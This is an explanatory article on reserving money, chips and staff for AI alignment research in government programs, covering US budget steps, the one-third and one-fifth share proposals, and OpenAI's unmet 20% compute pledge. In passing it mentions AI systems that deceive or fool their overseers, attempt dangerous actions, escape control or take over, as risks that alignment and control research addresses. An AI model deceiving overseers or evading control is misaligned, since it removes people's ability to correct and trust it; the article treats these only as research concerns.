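# Reserving funds and computing power for alignment research in government AI programs

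## What does it mean to reserve part of a government AI program for alignment research?

Alignment research is research on making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers and overseers intend. Since 2023, researchers and advocates have proposed that funders of AI development reserve a fixed share of their resources for it, or for safety work more broadly. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors asked for a third of AI research budgets, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, pledged a fifth of its computing power. Most of the debate has concerned companies. A reserve in a government program works differently, because several officials handle public money before anybody spends it, and any of them can shrink the reserve.

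In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. Suppose Congress puts $10 billion into such a program. A group of well-known alignment researchers, whose endorsement the bill's sponsors want, says it will support the bill only if 20% goes to alignment research, and the sponsors agree. It is still unclear whether the 20% means $2 billion, a fifth of the chips, or a fifth of the staff, and whether it is a binding requirement or only a goal. Someone would also have to decide whether testing the finished model for knowledge of bioweapons counts as alignment research.

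### What counts as alignment research

Britain has a public fund for alignment research, so its officials have had to decide what counts. The UK government's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, defines alignment as "steering advanced AI systems to reliably act as we intend them to". In *Our priority research areas*, the AI Security Institute, a government research body, turns this into two questions for applicants: how can people prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when the systems attempt them, and how can people design systems that do not attempt them in the first place? Many researchers call work on the first question "AI control", and some would treat it as separate from alignment, but the British fund pays for work on both.

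Three related kinds of work fall outside the definition. Misuse prevention deals with cases where a system does what its user wants, but the user wants something terrible, such as help making a pathogen. Product testing measures how a finished system behaves, and it can find a fault without showing how to fix it. Security protects the model from theft and sabotage. All three are part of "AI safety" in the broad sense, and a government has good reasons to fund them, but it could spend a program's whole safety budget on them without learning why its models pursue the wrong aims.

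The line between alignment research and testing is blurred. For example, an experiment that checks whether a model deceives its overseers is a test, but alignment researchers also need it to know whether their methods work.

### What a program can reserve, and how firmly

To ring-fence a resource is to reserve it for one purpose and bar its use for any other. (The word "reserve" alone is treacherous in American budget law. In GAO's *Budget Glossary* (2005), from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, it covers money that the executive holds back for contingencies or savings, which is nearly the opposite of what the advocates want.)

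Money is the easiest resource to reserve because agencies already keep accounts of it. But experiments on large models also need chips, and a grant does not help much if researchers have to wait for every chip. A program can therefore reserve a compute share, which is the part of its computing capacity set aside for a purpose. This share can be measured in accelerator-hours, where one accelerator-hour is an hour's use of one of the specialized chips that train and run AI models. When the UK government launched its Alignment Project fund, it offered money and computing power separately, announcing grants of up to £1 million for researchers and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services.

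Staff are the resource that advocates mention least. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, lists both staff and money. NIST's AI work has 93 positions and $56.0 million in fiscal year 2026, and the agency requests 127 positions and $73.0 million for 2027. Excluding one-off projects that members of Congress requested, AI has about 6.6% of the money and 3.8% of the positions in NIST's main research account in 2026. A rule that AI must get "5% of the account" would therefore be met that year if it referred to money, but not if it referred to positions.

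Promises also differ in how binding they are. A target is a figure somebody intends to reach, and missing it causes some embarrassment. A floor is a minimum amount or percentage that must go to a purpose. For example, Congress' *Public Law 119–74* (2026), the spending law for the Commerce Department and several other agencies, requires that "not less than $16,400,000" of the International Trade Administration's money go to enforcing antidumping and countervailing duties on goods from China. Floors are easy to confuse with ceilings. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement that accompanied the same law, which sets a floor of "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research. The statement then provides "up to" $10 million to expand that work through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing body. This second figure is a ceiling, so taken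 literally it allows spending nothing on the expansion.

A fixed amount becomes a smaller share of a program as the program grows. If the imaginary $10 billion project grows to $40 billion, a floor of $2 billion falls from 20% of the budget to 5%. A percentage floor grows with the program, but it can conflict with other percentage floors. *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall, proposes that each leading AI developer use at least 75% of its computing power to serve businesses, researchers and the public. Adding a floor of one third for safety would bring the total above 100%, while a floor of one fifth would leave at most 5% for training new models.

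The most secure way to reserve money for alignment research is to put it in a separate fund with its own managers, so that people building a model can't divert it to a training run. Britain's Alignment Project is such a fund. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025), and by February 2026 it had £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. A separate fund protects the money already in it, but the fund may not be renewed. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round for that summer, but by mid-August the institute's *The Alignment Project* said a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

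### Why advocates want a reserve at all

Advocates of a reserve argue that if managers fund alignment research only as the need arises, it will lose out to work with deadlines. A team that is about to train a model can say exactly how a month's delay would affect its work. An alignment team is often working on a problem that will become serious in some later system, and it can rarely say when. So when the two teams compete for the same chips each quarter, the managers lend them to the team with the deadline. Each loan may be sensible by itself, but after eight quarters the alignment team has had very little computing time. A reserve sets aside a share for alignment research in advance, so managers don't have to decide it again each quarter.

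Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* quotes Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK institute, as saying that alignment progress is "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development". His institute funds such research, so he may not be impartial, but his view explains why people in the field worry about a slow, unprotected budget.

The pressure is clearest in companies. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, another opinion column, cites Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. The column argues that such commitments, together with quarterly guidance to shareholders, give the company a powerful incentive against any pause. A public program has no shareholders, but it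 faces pressure from elections, foreign rivals, contractors, and legislators with a laboratory in the district. The NIST account shows how a strong patron can protect funding. In the 2026 law, Congress set aside $405,331,366 of that account for projects its own members had requested and forbade the transfer of that money to any other purpose, while CAISI's "up to" $10 million appeared in the accompanying statement.

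One argument against a reserve is that managers who allocate resources each quarter know which projects are promising, whether there are enough competent people to hire, and whether the chips would otherwise sit idle, while a percentage written into law is set without this information. The disagreement is over whether managers' bias toward near deadlines leads to larger errors than a fixed percentage that doesn't adjust to circumstances. The answer probably differs between a small grant program and a race to build the most capable system in the world.

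### Which programs

Here, a public AI program means any AI research, development or infrastructure that a government pays for or runs. Some programs are modest, such as research grants like the British ones. Others give researchers access to computing, as the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource does in the United States. Federal Budget IQ lists $30 million for that pilot in 2026. The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's effort to apply AI to science, combines public and private resources. Townhall reports that AI developers have committed $2.4 billion in computing power to it. Governments can also own data centers outright.

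A government could go further and own the developers themselves. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reported that President Trump had joined Senator Bernie Sanders in considering partial government ownership of AI companies. The most extensive program would be a state-run project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. Such a project has so far only been proposed. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the current AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to War on the Rocks, but he was describing a race among companies.

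The form a reserve takes depends on the program. In a grant program it is a budget line, and in a data center it is a place in the queue for chips. In a state-run AGI project it would have to cover money, chips and people, and the director responsible for protecting it would also be under orders to finish the system.

### The path of a federal dollar

In the United States, money for any of these programs goes through five steps: authorization, appropriation, apportionment, obligation and payment. Funding for NIST, which houses CAISI, is a recent example. CAISI does more testing than alignment research, but alignment money that Congress placed there would go through the same steps.

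An authorization is a law that sets up a program or lets it continue, often with a maximum sum, but it supplies no money. USGS, the federal geological survey, defines appropriation in its budget glossary as the second of two steps, after authorization. A draft bill from the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026), dated April 21, 2026, has a subtitle on CAISI and belongs to the authorization stage. If a bill like this passed and authorized $100 million a year for alignment research, the authorization alone would not let CAISI sign a contract for any amount. Advocates who stop work once such a bill passes may find that the research is never funded.

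An appropriation is a law that lets an agency commit and spend public money for stated purposes within a stated time. For fiscal year 2026, which began on October 1, 2025, the House passed NIST's appropriation on January 8 and the Senate on January 15, and it became law on January 23, 2026. Congress gave NIST's research account $1,249,239,000, "to remain available until expended". The paragraph of the law that provides this money mentions neither AI nor CAISI. The $10 million figure appears only in the explanatory statement, and how far such a statement binds an agency depends on the wording of the law. A program can therefore lose its reserve without anyone voting against it if the drafters leave the reserve out of the binding text.

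Next, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) apportions the money, which means that it releases the appropriation to the agency by period or by project. The Antideficiency Act, in the summary by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, forbids agencies to commit money ahead of an appropriation or beyond the amounts available. In a letter of March 6, OMB (2026) released 15 more calendar days of NIST's research money. On March 20 OMB extended this to April 10. Only on that day, more than six months into the fiscal year, did OMB apportion the account through to the fourth quarter, with $306,886,520 for the third quarter and $87,445,098 for the fourth. The members' projects have a line of their own, for the full $405,331,366. CAISI has none, so whatever it receives sits in a pool of about $908 million that OMB divided only by quarter. Delay is the obvious danger at this step: two or three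 weeks of money at a time is a poor basis for hiring a research team. (Whether a president may go further and refuse to release the money is a separate legal question.)

An obligation is a legal commitment to pay, such as a signed contract or an awarded grant. The CAISI money can't be tracked at this stage because it has no line of its own, but a related sum does. In July 2024 the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology, began a $10,000,000 investment in AI evaluation at NIST. OpenOMB's *Scientific and Technical Research and Services* lists one transfer of $5.7 million under the title "Pioneering AI Safety for a Smarter Future", and NIST records another $4.3 million from the same source in 2025, which would bring the total to $10 million. According to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*, NIST had obligated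 $6,229,842 by the end of April 2026. That was about 62% of the investment after 21 months, although none of the money had been taken away.

Contract announcements can mislead in the same way. OrangeSlices AI's *GBS beats out 19 to win NIST Artificial Intelligence Standards Development* gives a total value of $7,255,284 for a four-year contract, but NIST had obligated $1,753,826 of that. Money that an agency does not obligate in time can expire. Money in NIST's research account does not, because its appropriation has no end date, and NIST carried over $81.0 million of unobligated money from fiscal year 2025. But managers may still commit unobligated money to something else in the same account.

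Payment is the last step, and it can come weeks or years after the obligation. GAO defines budget authority as the power to enter into obligations that lead to "immediate or future outlays", and outlays are the payments. According to HigherGov (2026), NIST ordered four Nvidia servers for AI work on August 25, 2026, and obligated $2,189,867 for an order that ran to October 29. The Treasury would normally pay after delivery. The public listing does not link the servers to CAISI. If an agency bought four such servers with money reserved for alignment research, its accounts would show that it had spent every dollar as Congress intended. But unless someone had also reserved the accelerator-hours, another team could be using the servers the following month.

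In parliamentary systems such as the UK's, ministers draw up the spending plans and normally control the majority that approves them, so the legislature seldom adds a reserve against the government's wishes. A British reserve for alignment research therefore depends mainly on ministers and the Treasury, who can enlarge it or let it lapse without the kind of contest that the president and Congress have over the US budget.

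## Why one third or one fifth, and not some other share?

The researchers who demanded 20% of the imaginary $10 billion program chose the same share as in OpenAI's pledge. They could as easily have demanded the third that prominent academics had asked for, which would have been about $1.3 billion more. The academics published no calculation behind their figure.

### What the one-third proposal asks for

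The best-known wording comes from *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a short paper published in October 2023 by Bengio, Hinton and 22 colleagues. It calls on "major tech companies and public funders" to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on "ensuring safety and ethical use". The paper describes this amount as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful.

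The share applies to the research and development budget, which can be much smaller than the whole budget. Suppose the $10 billion program spends $7 billion on buildings and chips. If its accountants class that money as construction and equipment, the research budget is $3 billion, and a third of that is $1 billion, or 10% of the program's whole budget.

"Safety and ethical use" is also much broader than alignment research, so a program could meet the request by spending its whole third on checking hiring software for racial bias. However, most of the technical problems the paper lists are close to alignment: overseeing systems that can fool their overseers, making systems behave predictably in new situations, understanding their inner workings, evaluating their risks, and preparing for failures that are so far mainly theoretical.

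*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), the revised version published in Science in May 2024, keeps the one third and the addressees but ties the money to nine headings instead of five. The additions include reducing bias, assessing risks to society as a whole, and building defenses against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats. About five of the nine headings fit the definition of alignment research used here. If a funder split the third evenly among all nine, which nobody has proposed, alignment research would get about 18.5% of the research budget. A third for safety and a fifth for alignment may therefore be closer than they look.

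The Science version adds an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety. Bengio and colleagues cite two sources for it, a 2022 study by Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya (Acharya also co-authored the Science paper) and an online almanac from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University. The almanac's researchers trained a machine-learning model to pick out safety articles from a very large collection of scholarly work. According to the observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the model found about 45,000 safety articles published from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research.

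The observatory's researchers chose a very broad definition and warn that the model makes mistakes. An earlier edition of the count, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, included clusters of articles on gender bias, algorithmic fairness and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. Alignment research as defined here would therefore make up less than 2%. But the count omits unpublished company research and gives a workshop paper the same weight as a three-year project that used thousands of chips. It is reasonable evidence that few researchers publish on safety, but it doesn't measure the share of money that safety receives, which is what the proposal concerns.

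### Other proposals that name a number

Hinton and Bengio both asked for something nearer to half before they settled on a third. At a Toronto conference in June 2023, Hinton suggested that government might encourage big AI companies to put "comparable resources" into understanding how AI could take control. He added that 99 very smart people were improving AI for every one trying to stop it from taking over. The University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves* reports both remarks. The 99-to-one ratio seems to be a figure of speech.

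Bengio went further at a US Senate hearing on July 25, 2023. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes him as calling for additional resources, "at least as much as we are collectively globally investing" in AI capabilities. He probably said this aloud, because *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) does not include the request. It compares the investment he wanted to the space program and nuclear technologies but gives no share.

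When the October paper appeared, Hemmadi (2023), in *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*, noted that Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one. It isn't clear why they came down to a third. The reason may have been political, since Bengio told TIME that his advocacy had evolved as he came to understand the problem and its politics better. Or they may not have seen a third as a reduction. If a company spends a third of its research budget on safety, a third on capabilities and a third on turning models into products, safety and capabilities are "comparable". But if everything outside safety counts as capabilities, safety gets only half as much as capabilities.

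A week after the paper, scientists from China, the United States, Britain and other countries issued a joint statement from the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The signatories included Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. They asked leading developers to commit at least one third of their AI research and development spending to safety, and government agencies to fund safety and governance research at universities and non-profits "in at least the same proportion" (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023).

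Hinton has since applied the one-third share to computing power, telling CBS News that companies should devote "like a third" of theirs to safety research.

| Proposer | Share for safety | Share of what | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, June 2023 | "Comparable resources" | Resources that go into improving AI | Big AI companies, with government encouragement |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% | Its own computing power | Itself |
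| Bengio, July 2023 | At least parity, so half or more of the combined total | Worldwide investment in AI capabilities | US Senate |
| Bengio and colleagues, October 2023 | At least one third | AI research and development budget | Major technology companies and public funders |
| Ditchley statement, October 2023 | At least one third | AI research and development spending | Leading AI developers |
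| Ditchley statement, October 2023 | "At least the same proportion" | Not specified | Government agencies, for universities and non-profits |
| Bengio and colleagues, May 2024 | At least one third | AI research and development budget | Major technology companies and public funders |
| Hinton, to CBS News | "Like a third" | Computing power | AI companies |

None of these proposals was written with a state-run AGI project in mind, and the Ditchley statement is hard to apply to one. As a leading developer, the project would be expected to spend a third of its own research budget on safety, and the government running it would be expected to fund outside researchers in a similar proportion. The statement doesn't specify whether the same money could count toward both. This matters a great deal to people inside the project, because a grant to a university doesn't give the project's own alignment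 team any chips.

Bengio has also proposed public laboratories, but without naming a share. *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023), sent to a working group of the US government's National AI Advisory Committee, describes a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies, mostly funded by governments, that would prepare defenses against AI systems that had escaped control. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, from December 2023, calls for several government-funded "Frontier AI labs" to work on alignment and countermeasures.

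Even a frontier laboratory devoted entirely to safety may need a reserve. It has to train very capable models, if only to learn how to defend against them, so its managers would still have to decide each month how many chips go to the training run and how many to the people studying whether the resulting model is safe.

### The argument for a fixed share

The argument begins with the claim that safety research gets less money than it is worth to society. The Ditchley signatories call AI safety "a global public good". Economists call something a public good if people can benefit from it without paying for it or using it up. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deception in AI models and publishes it, every other developer can use the method for free. The laboratory pays the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit, so it does less of this work than society as a whole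 would want.

Companies have more reason to fund some kinds of alignment research than others. In his December statement, Bengio writes that methods for making AI follow instructions would have "tremendous commercial value", and a company will pay for those without encouragement. Research on failures that customers can't see, or on systems that are still some years away, is more likely to be underfunded. The low publication count doesn't settle whether alignment research gets too little money. Bridge inspection takes a small share of what a country spends on bridges, and that share may be adequate.

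The next argument is that AI developers bear only part of the harm their systems might do. In the October 2023 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare careless developers to manufacturers who dump waste into rivers to cut costs. A company can't lose more than it owns. If its model causes ten times that much damage, other people bear nine tenths of the loss, and the company's managers have little financial reason to prevent that part.

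This premise is weaker for a public program than for a company, because a government is responsible for protecting its citizens, but it still partly holds. Most of the people a runaway system could hurt live in other countries. Officials who think a rival state is about to finish first may also cut safety work, even if they care about all their citizens, because they believe losing the race would be worse.

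Hinton sees the same problem among companies. In BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), he doubts that they would voluntarily reserve a third of their computing power, but thinks they might accept a requirement that applied to every company, since "it would be equally difficult for all of them". A floor in an American spending law would bind only the American program. Officials would still feel pressure to race unless other governments adopted a similar floor, which is perhaps the best reason to use the same round number as the statement Chinese scientists signed at Ditchley.

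The last premise is that people can monitor a number more easily than a judgment. Congress would need experts to judge whether a program does "adequate" alignment research, and the experts would disagree. An auditor could check whether the program spends a third on it by dividing one figure by another, but would need both figures. When CBS News asked the AI laboratories how much of their computing power went to safety research, none of them gave a number.

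Someone who accepts all of this has a good reason to want a minimum share, but no reason yet to set it at one third, because the same premises would support 15% or 60%.

### How to find the best share

In economic theory, the best division of a budget makes the last dollar spent on safety worth as much as the last dollar spent on capabilities. If the last safety dollar is worth more, the program should move money from capabilities to safety until the two are equal. They eventually become equal because returns diminish. The first alignment team does the most obviously useful experiments, leaving less useful ones for the tenth.

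The right share depends heavily on one's assumptions, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that in the $10 billion program, each doubling of capabilities spending brings $9 billion in benefits, while each doubling of safety spending lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. If a disaster would cost the country $100 billion, each doubling of safety spending is worth $1 billion (1% of $100 billion).

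The best split of the $10 billion between capabilities spending, *C*, and safety spending, *S*, maximizes 9 log₂*C* + *v* log₂*S*, where *v* is the value of doubling safety spending and all amounts are in billions of dollars. The value of an extra dollar is proportional to 9/*C* for capabilities and *v*/*S* for safety. Setting these equal gives a best safety share of *v*/(9 + *v*). With *v* = 1, that share is 10%, or $1 billion. Moving another $10 million from capabilities to safety at that point would avoid about $14 million of expected losses and give up about $14 million of benefits, so there is nothing to gain.

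The $100 billion loss could be only the part that falls on the country running the program, out of $600 billion worldwide. If officials count the full $600 billion, doubling safety spending is worth $6 billion and the best share becomes 6/15, or 40%, even though the technology, the researchers and the risk are the same as before. In this example, a fifth is the right share for officials who count $225 billion of losses, and a third is right for those who count $450 billion.

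Officials who don't know which loss figure to use can compare the consequences of being wrong. The next table shows how far each share's result falls short of the best available one.

| Share for safety | Shortfall if the relevant loss is $100 billion | Shortfall if it is $600 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | $6.7 billion |
| 20% | $0.5 billion | $2.3 billion |
| One third | $2.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
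| 40% | $3.3 billion | none |

Spending too little on safety is the worse mistake in this example. Choosing 10% when 40% was right causes about twice as much loss as the reverse. An official who considered the two loss figures equally likely would choose 28%, which is between one fifth and one third. That result comes from invented inputs, so it doesn't support either share. The asymmetry also depends on the inputs, but it will appear whenever the possible disaster is large compared with the benefits of going faster.

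The example also fails at the scale of disaster that worries many advocates. If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, the formula gives safety 99% of the budget. A program that took this seriously would stop building the system until it knew more, rather than keep 1% for building it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed the Ditchley statement, said that if developers can't demonstrate the safety of their approach, "they cannot build or deploy their systems". A fixed share makes most sense for people who think the danger is serious but not serious enough to stop the program, and not everyone who has endorsed a fixed share holds that view.

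### Objections

There may be too few researchers to use the money well. Britain's Alignment Project has about £450,000 for each of its projects, and a third of the $10 billion program would pay for thousands of that size. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page ranks Carnegie Mellon University first in the world, with 646 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, or about 108 a year, even under the observatory's broad definition. If a sudden increase in funding mostly raised the salaries of people who already do this work, each doubling of funding would reduce risk by less. In the example with the $600 billion loss, if each doubling reduced risk by a third of a percentage point instead of a full point, the best share would fall from 40% to 18%.

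Advocates can reply that the field grows when it gets more money. By the Emerging Technology Observatory's count, the yearly number of safety articles roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023. But going from 2% of AI research to a third means growing about 25-fold even if the rest of the field doesn't grow, which would take around eleven years at the 2018–2023 pace. Programs can spend money on computing power sooner, since a small team can use many chips. Bengio and colleagues also suggest prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product that meets its specification if someone makes one. These cost little until someone succeeds. The objection seems right about the first few years, and a sensible floor would start low and rise on a published schedule. A project that expects to finish in four years has less time to raise its floor gradually, and would probably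 have to spend most of its early reserve on chips.

Safety research could also speed up capabilities. Alignment researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the kind they prefer. This method helped turn language models into popular products. If a third of the budget produces more methods like this, the reserve could accelerate the race it was meant to make safer.

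Whether this counts against a reserve depends on what one thinks of faster progress. An official who wants both safety and speed would want a larger share if a method provides both, while someone who thinks speed is itself the danger would want a smaller share for such work, possibly zero. Both can agree that a reserve should favor problems that developers wouldn't solve anyway on the way to a better product. Bengio and colleagues argue that the problems on their list are of this kind, because more computing power and bigger models won't solve them. They also concede that some aspects of robustness improve as models grow, so a funder would have to check the list item by item.

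A required minimum can also become the most that a program spends. Once a law requires a third, a manager who has spent a third can refuse further requests on the grounds that the program has met its obligation. The one-third proposals in both papers and the Ditchley statement set a minimum, and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who co-wrote the papers and signed the statement, says in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* that one third "should be the minimum". This wording allows programs to spend more but doesn't require it, and managers with deadlines seldom do.

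If safety now gets a few percent of a program's resources, a minimum of one third would be a large improvement even if it came to be treated as a maximum, whereas a 5% minimum treated that way could leave the program worse off than no rule. In the Science version of their paper, Bengio and colleagues recommend safety requirements that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. A law could raise the minimum share in the same way, for example from 20% to one third once the program's models can do most of its research.

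The remaining complaint, which seems to be true, is that someone picked one third because it is easy to say. It is a simple fraction, memorable in English and Chinese, and no published model produces it. That simplicity can also justify the choice, because competitors who want to hold each other to a standard need a figure they can agree on without first settling the value of human survival. In the example, a share a few points away from the best one is also only slightly worse.

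The greater risk with a simple rule is that people will comply with it without serving its purpose. Bengio explained the alignment problem to the Senate by comparing it to a contract, where one party can follow the wording but use loopholes to defeat the intent. A spending floor has the same weakness, because a program under pressure to finish would have a strong incentive to label ordinary engineering as "safety".

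For that reason, some advocates would rather regulate the result than the budget. Bengio's main recommendation in December 2023 was that developers of potentially catastrophic systems should have to show that the systems are safe before training them fully. He expected such a rule to give companies a strong incentive to invest in alignment research, and they would then find the right amount for themselves. The rule needs a regulator willing to stop a project. In a state-run project, the government would be judging its own evidence under the same pressure to finish that made the rule necessary, so it may be worth also having a fixed share that outsiders can check, even if the number is arbitrary.

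## What became of OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power?

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment research. Less than a year later it disbanded the team it had set up to lead the work. People who worked with the team say it received a small fraction of the promised amount, while OpenAI said in 2024 that it was keeping the promise. These claims could both be true, because OpenAI never published how it would measure the promised amount.

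### The announcement

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), an announcement dated July 5. The company was starting a team, led by its cofounder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, to work out how people could control superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI wanted to solve the core technical problems in four years, and it pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the work.

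The research plan depended on computing power. The team intended to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast numbers of chips to help align more capable systems. The team would need a way to train models on tasks that people find hard to judge, and ways to check the resulting model for bad behavior. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. Leike seemed pleased with the allocation. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes him as saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

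How much computing power OpenAI pledged depends on how one reads the pledge. "To date" seems to exclude chips that OpenAI bought or rented after July 2023. "Secured" could mean only chips already running, or it could include chips on order. "Over the next four years" could mean that alignment researchers would have a fifth of those chips for the whole period, or that they would gradually use a smaller total amount of computing time.

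Many readers probably didn't notice any of this. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years", under a headline about a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. Someone who read only the headline would expect the alignment researchers' computing power to grow with the company's.

### Ten months of quarterly budgets

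Most of what outsiders know about the next ten months comes from anonymous sources. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI never gave the team a separate allocation (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). They said the team got its chips through the company's ordinary computing budget, which managers reassess every quarter, and that its total never came close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

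Between budget meetings, OpenAI's researchers could ask for "flex" compute, which is extra capacity for new projects. According to the same people, executives routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

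OpenAI had announced a reserve, but by these accounts it left the chips in the common pool, and the team had to argue for them like every other team. A reserve is supposed to prevent this quarterly competition for chips.

The team also could not easily show that OpenAI had broken its pledge. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have been 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1 or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. The team still produced research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but the source said that the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

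Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage of computing power began. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five sources said access to chips got worse after this. Sources also said that in Sutskever the team had lost the only member with enough political capital to win arguments over computing power. Another source said the team had faced shortages from the start.

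If access was good until November, the pledge had some effect for as long as a powerful executive backed it. If the shortages began in July, even a team led by the chief scientist, who also sat on the board, could not get the computing power the company had publicly promised. A July start seems somewhat more likely to me on this evidence, since a problem that "worsened" must already have existed.

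In May 2024 OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, and Leike resigned the same week. He wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike publicly and described an approach to safety that put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones.

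Almost two years later, in April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that included a figure for the shortfall. *OpenAI #16*, a blog post by Zvi that is very critical of the company, quotes the investigation at length. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the reporters that it had received between 1 and 2% of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". If the 1 to 2% is a count of chips, the team's share of the useful computing power was even smaller.

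The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. The reporters write that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The New Yorker put the potential value of the pledged computing power at more than a billion dollars, which is more than $40 million per person for a team of 25. An executive might understandably balk at that amount, but it was just as large in July 2023, when OpenAI was using the pledge to recruit. Leike told the reporters that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

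It seems well established that the team was short of chips, but the figure of 1 to 2% is less certain, since nobody has published the records behind it. The sources are mostly anonymous, researchers who lost a fight over resources are not neutral, and some of the New Yorker's four sources may be among Fortune's six. But Kahn's sources had a reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back vested equity from former employees who criticized it. (Altman said that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it.) Leike and another former employee, Saunders, also went on the record. Saunders (2024) told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers "resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed".

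### OpenAI's answer to the senators

On July 22, 2024, five US senators sent OpenAI a letter asking whether it would honor its commitment to dedicate 20% "of its computing resources" to AI safety research (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it would not, what percentage it was dedicating instead.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on July 31 that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He wrote that the company had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured, and had always intended them for safety work across the company, not for one team. He did not say how much OpenAI had delivered so far. The senators had asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, so he could answer yes without giving one. Altman repeated the commitment on X the next day,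 in a post that NDTV reproduced.

The promise changed a little each time somebody restated it:

| Statement | Share of what | For what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Computing power "secured to date" | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| Senators' letter, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | AI safety research | Not specified |
| Kwon's reply, July 2024 | Computing resources OpenAI had secured | AI safety | Multiple years |
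| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not specified |

The announcement gives OpenAI some support, because it did not clearly entitle the new team to the whole 20% of computing power. Its opening lines mention the team and the 20% in one sentence, and most readers would conclude that the chips were for the team. Further down, however, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", including by scaling new methods up to deployment.

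The announcement gives much less support to Kwon's account of what the computing power was for. OpenAI had pledged it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on misuse, bias and disinformation. A filter that stops ChatGPT from giving out recipes for explosives could count toward the 20% under Kwon's wording, but probably not under the original wording.

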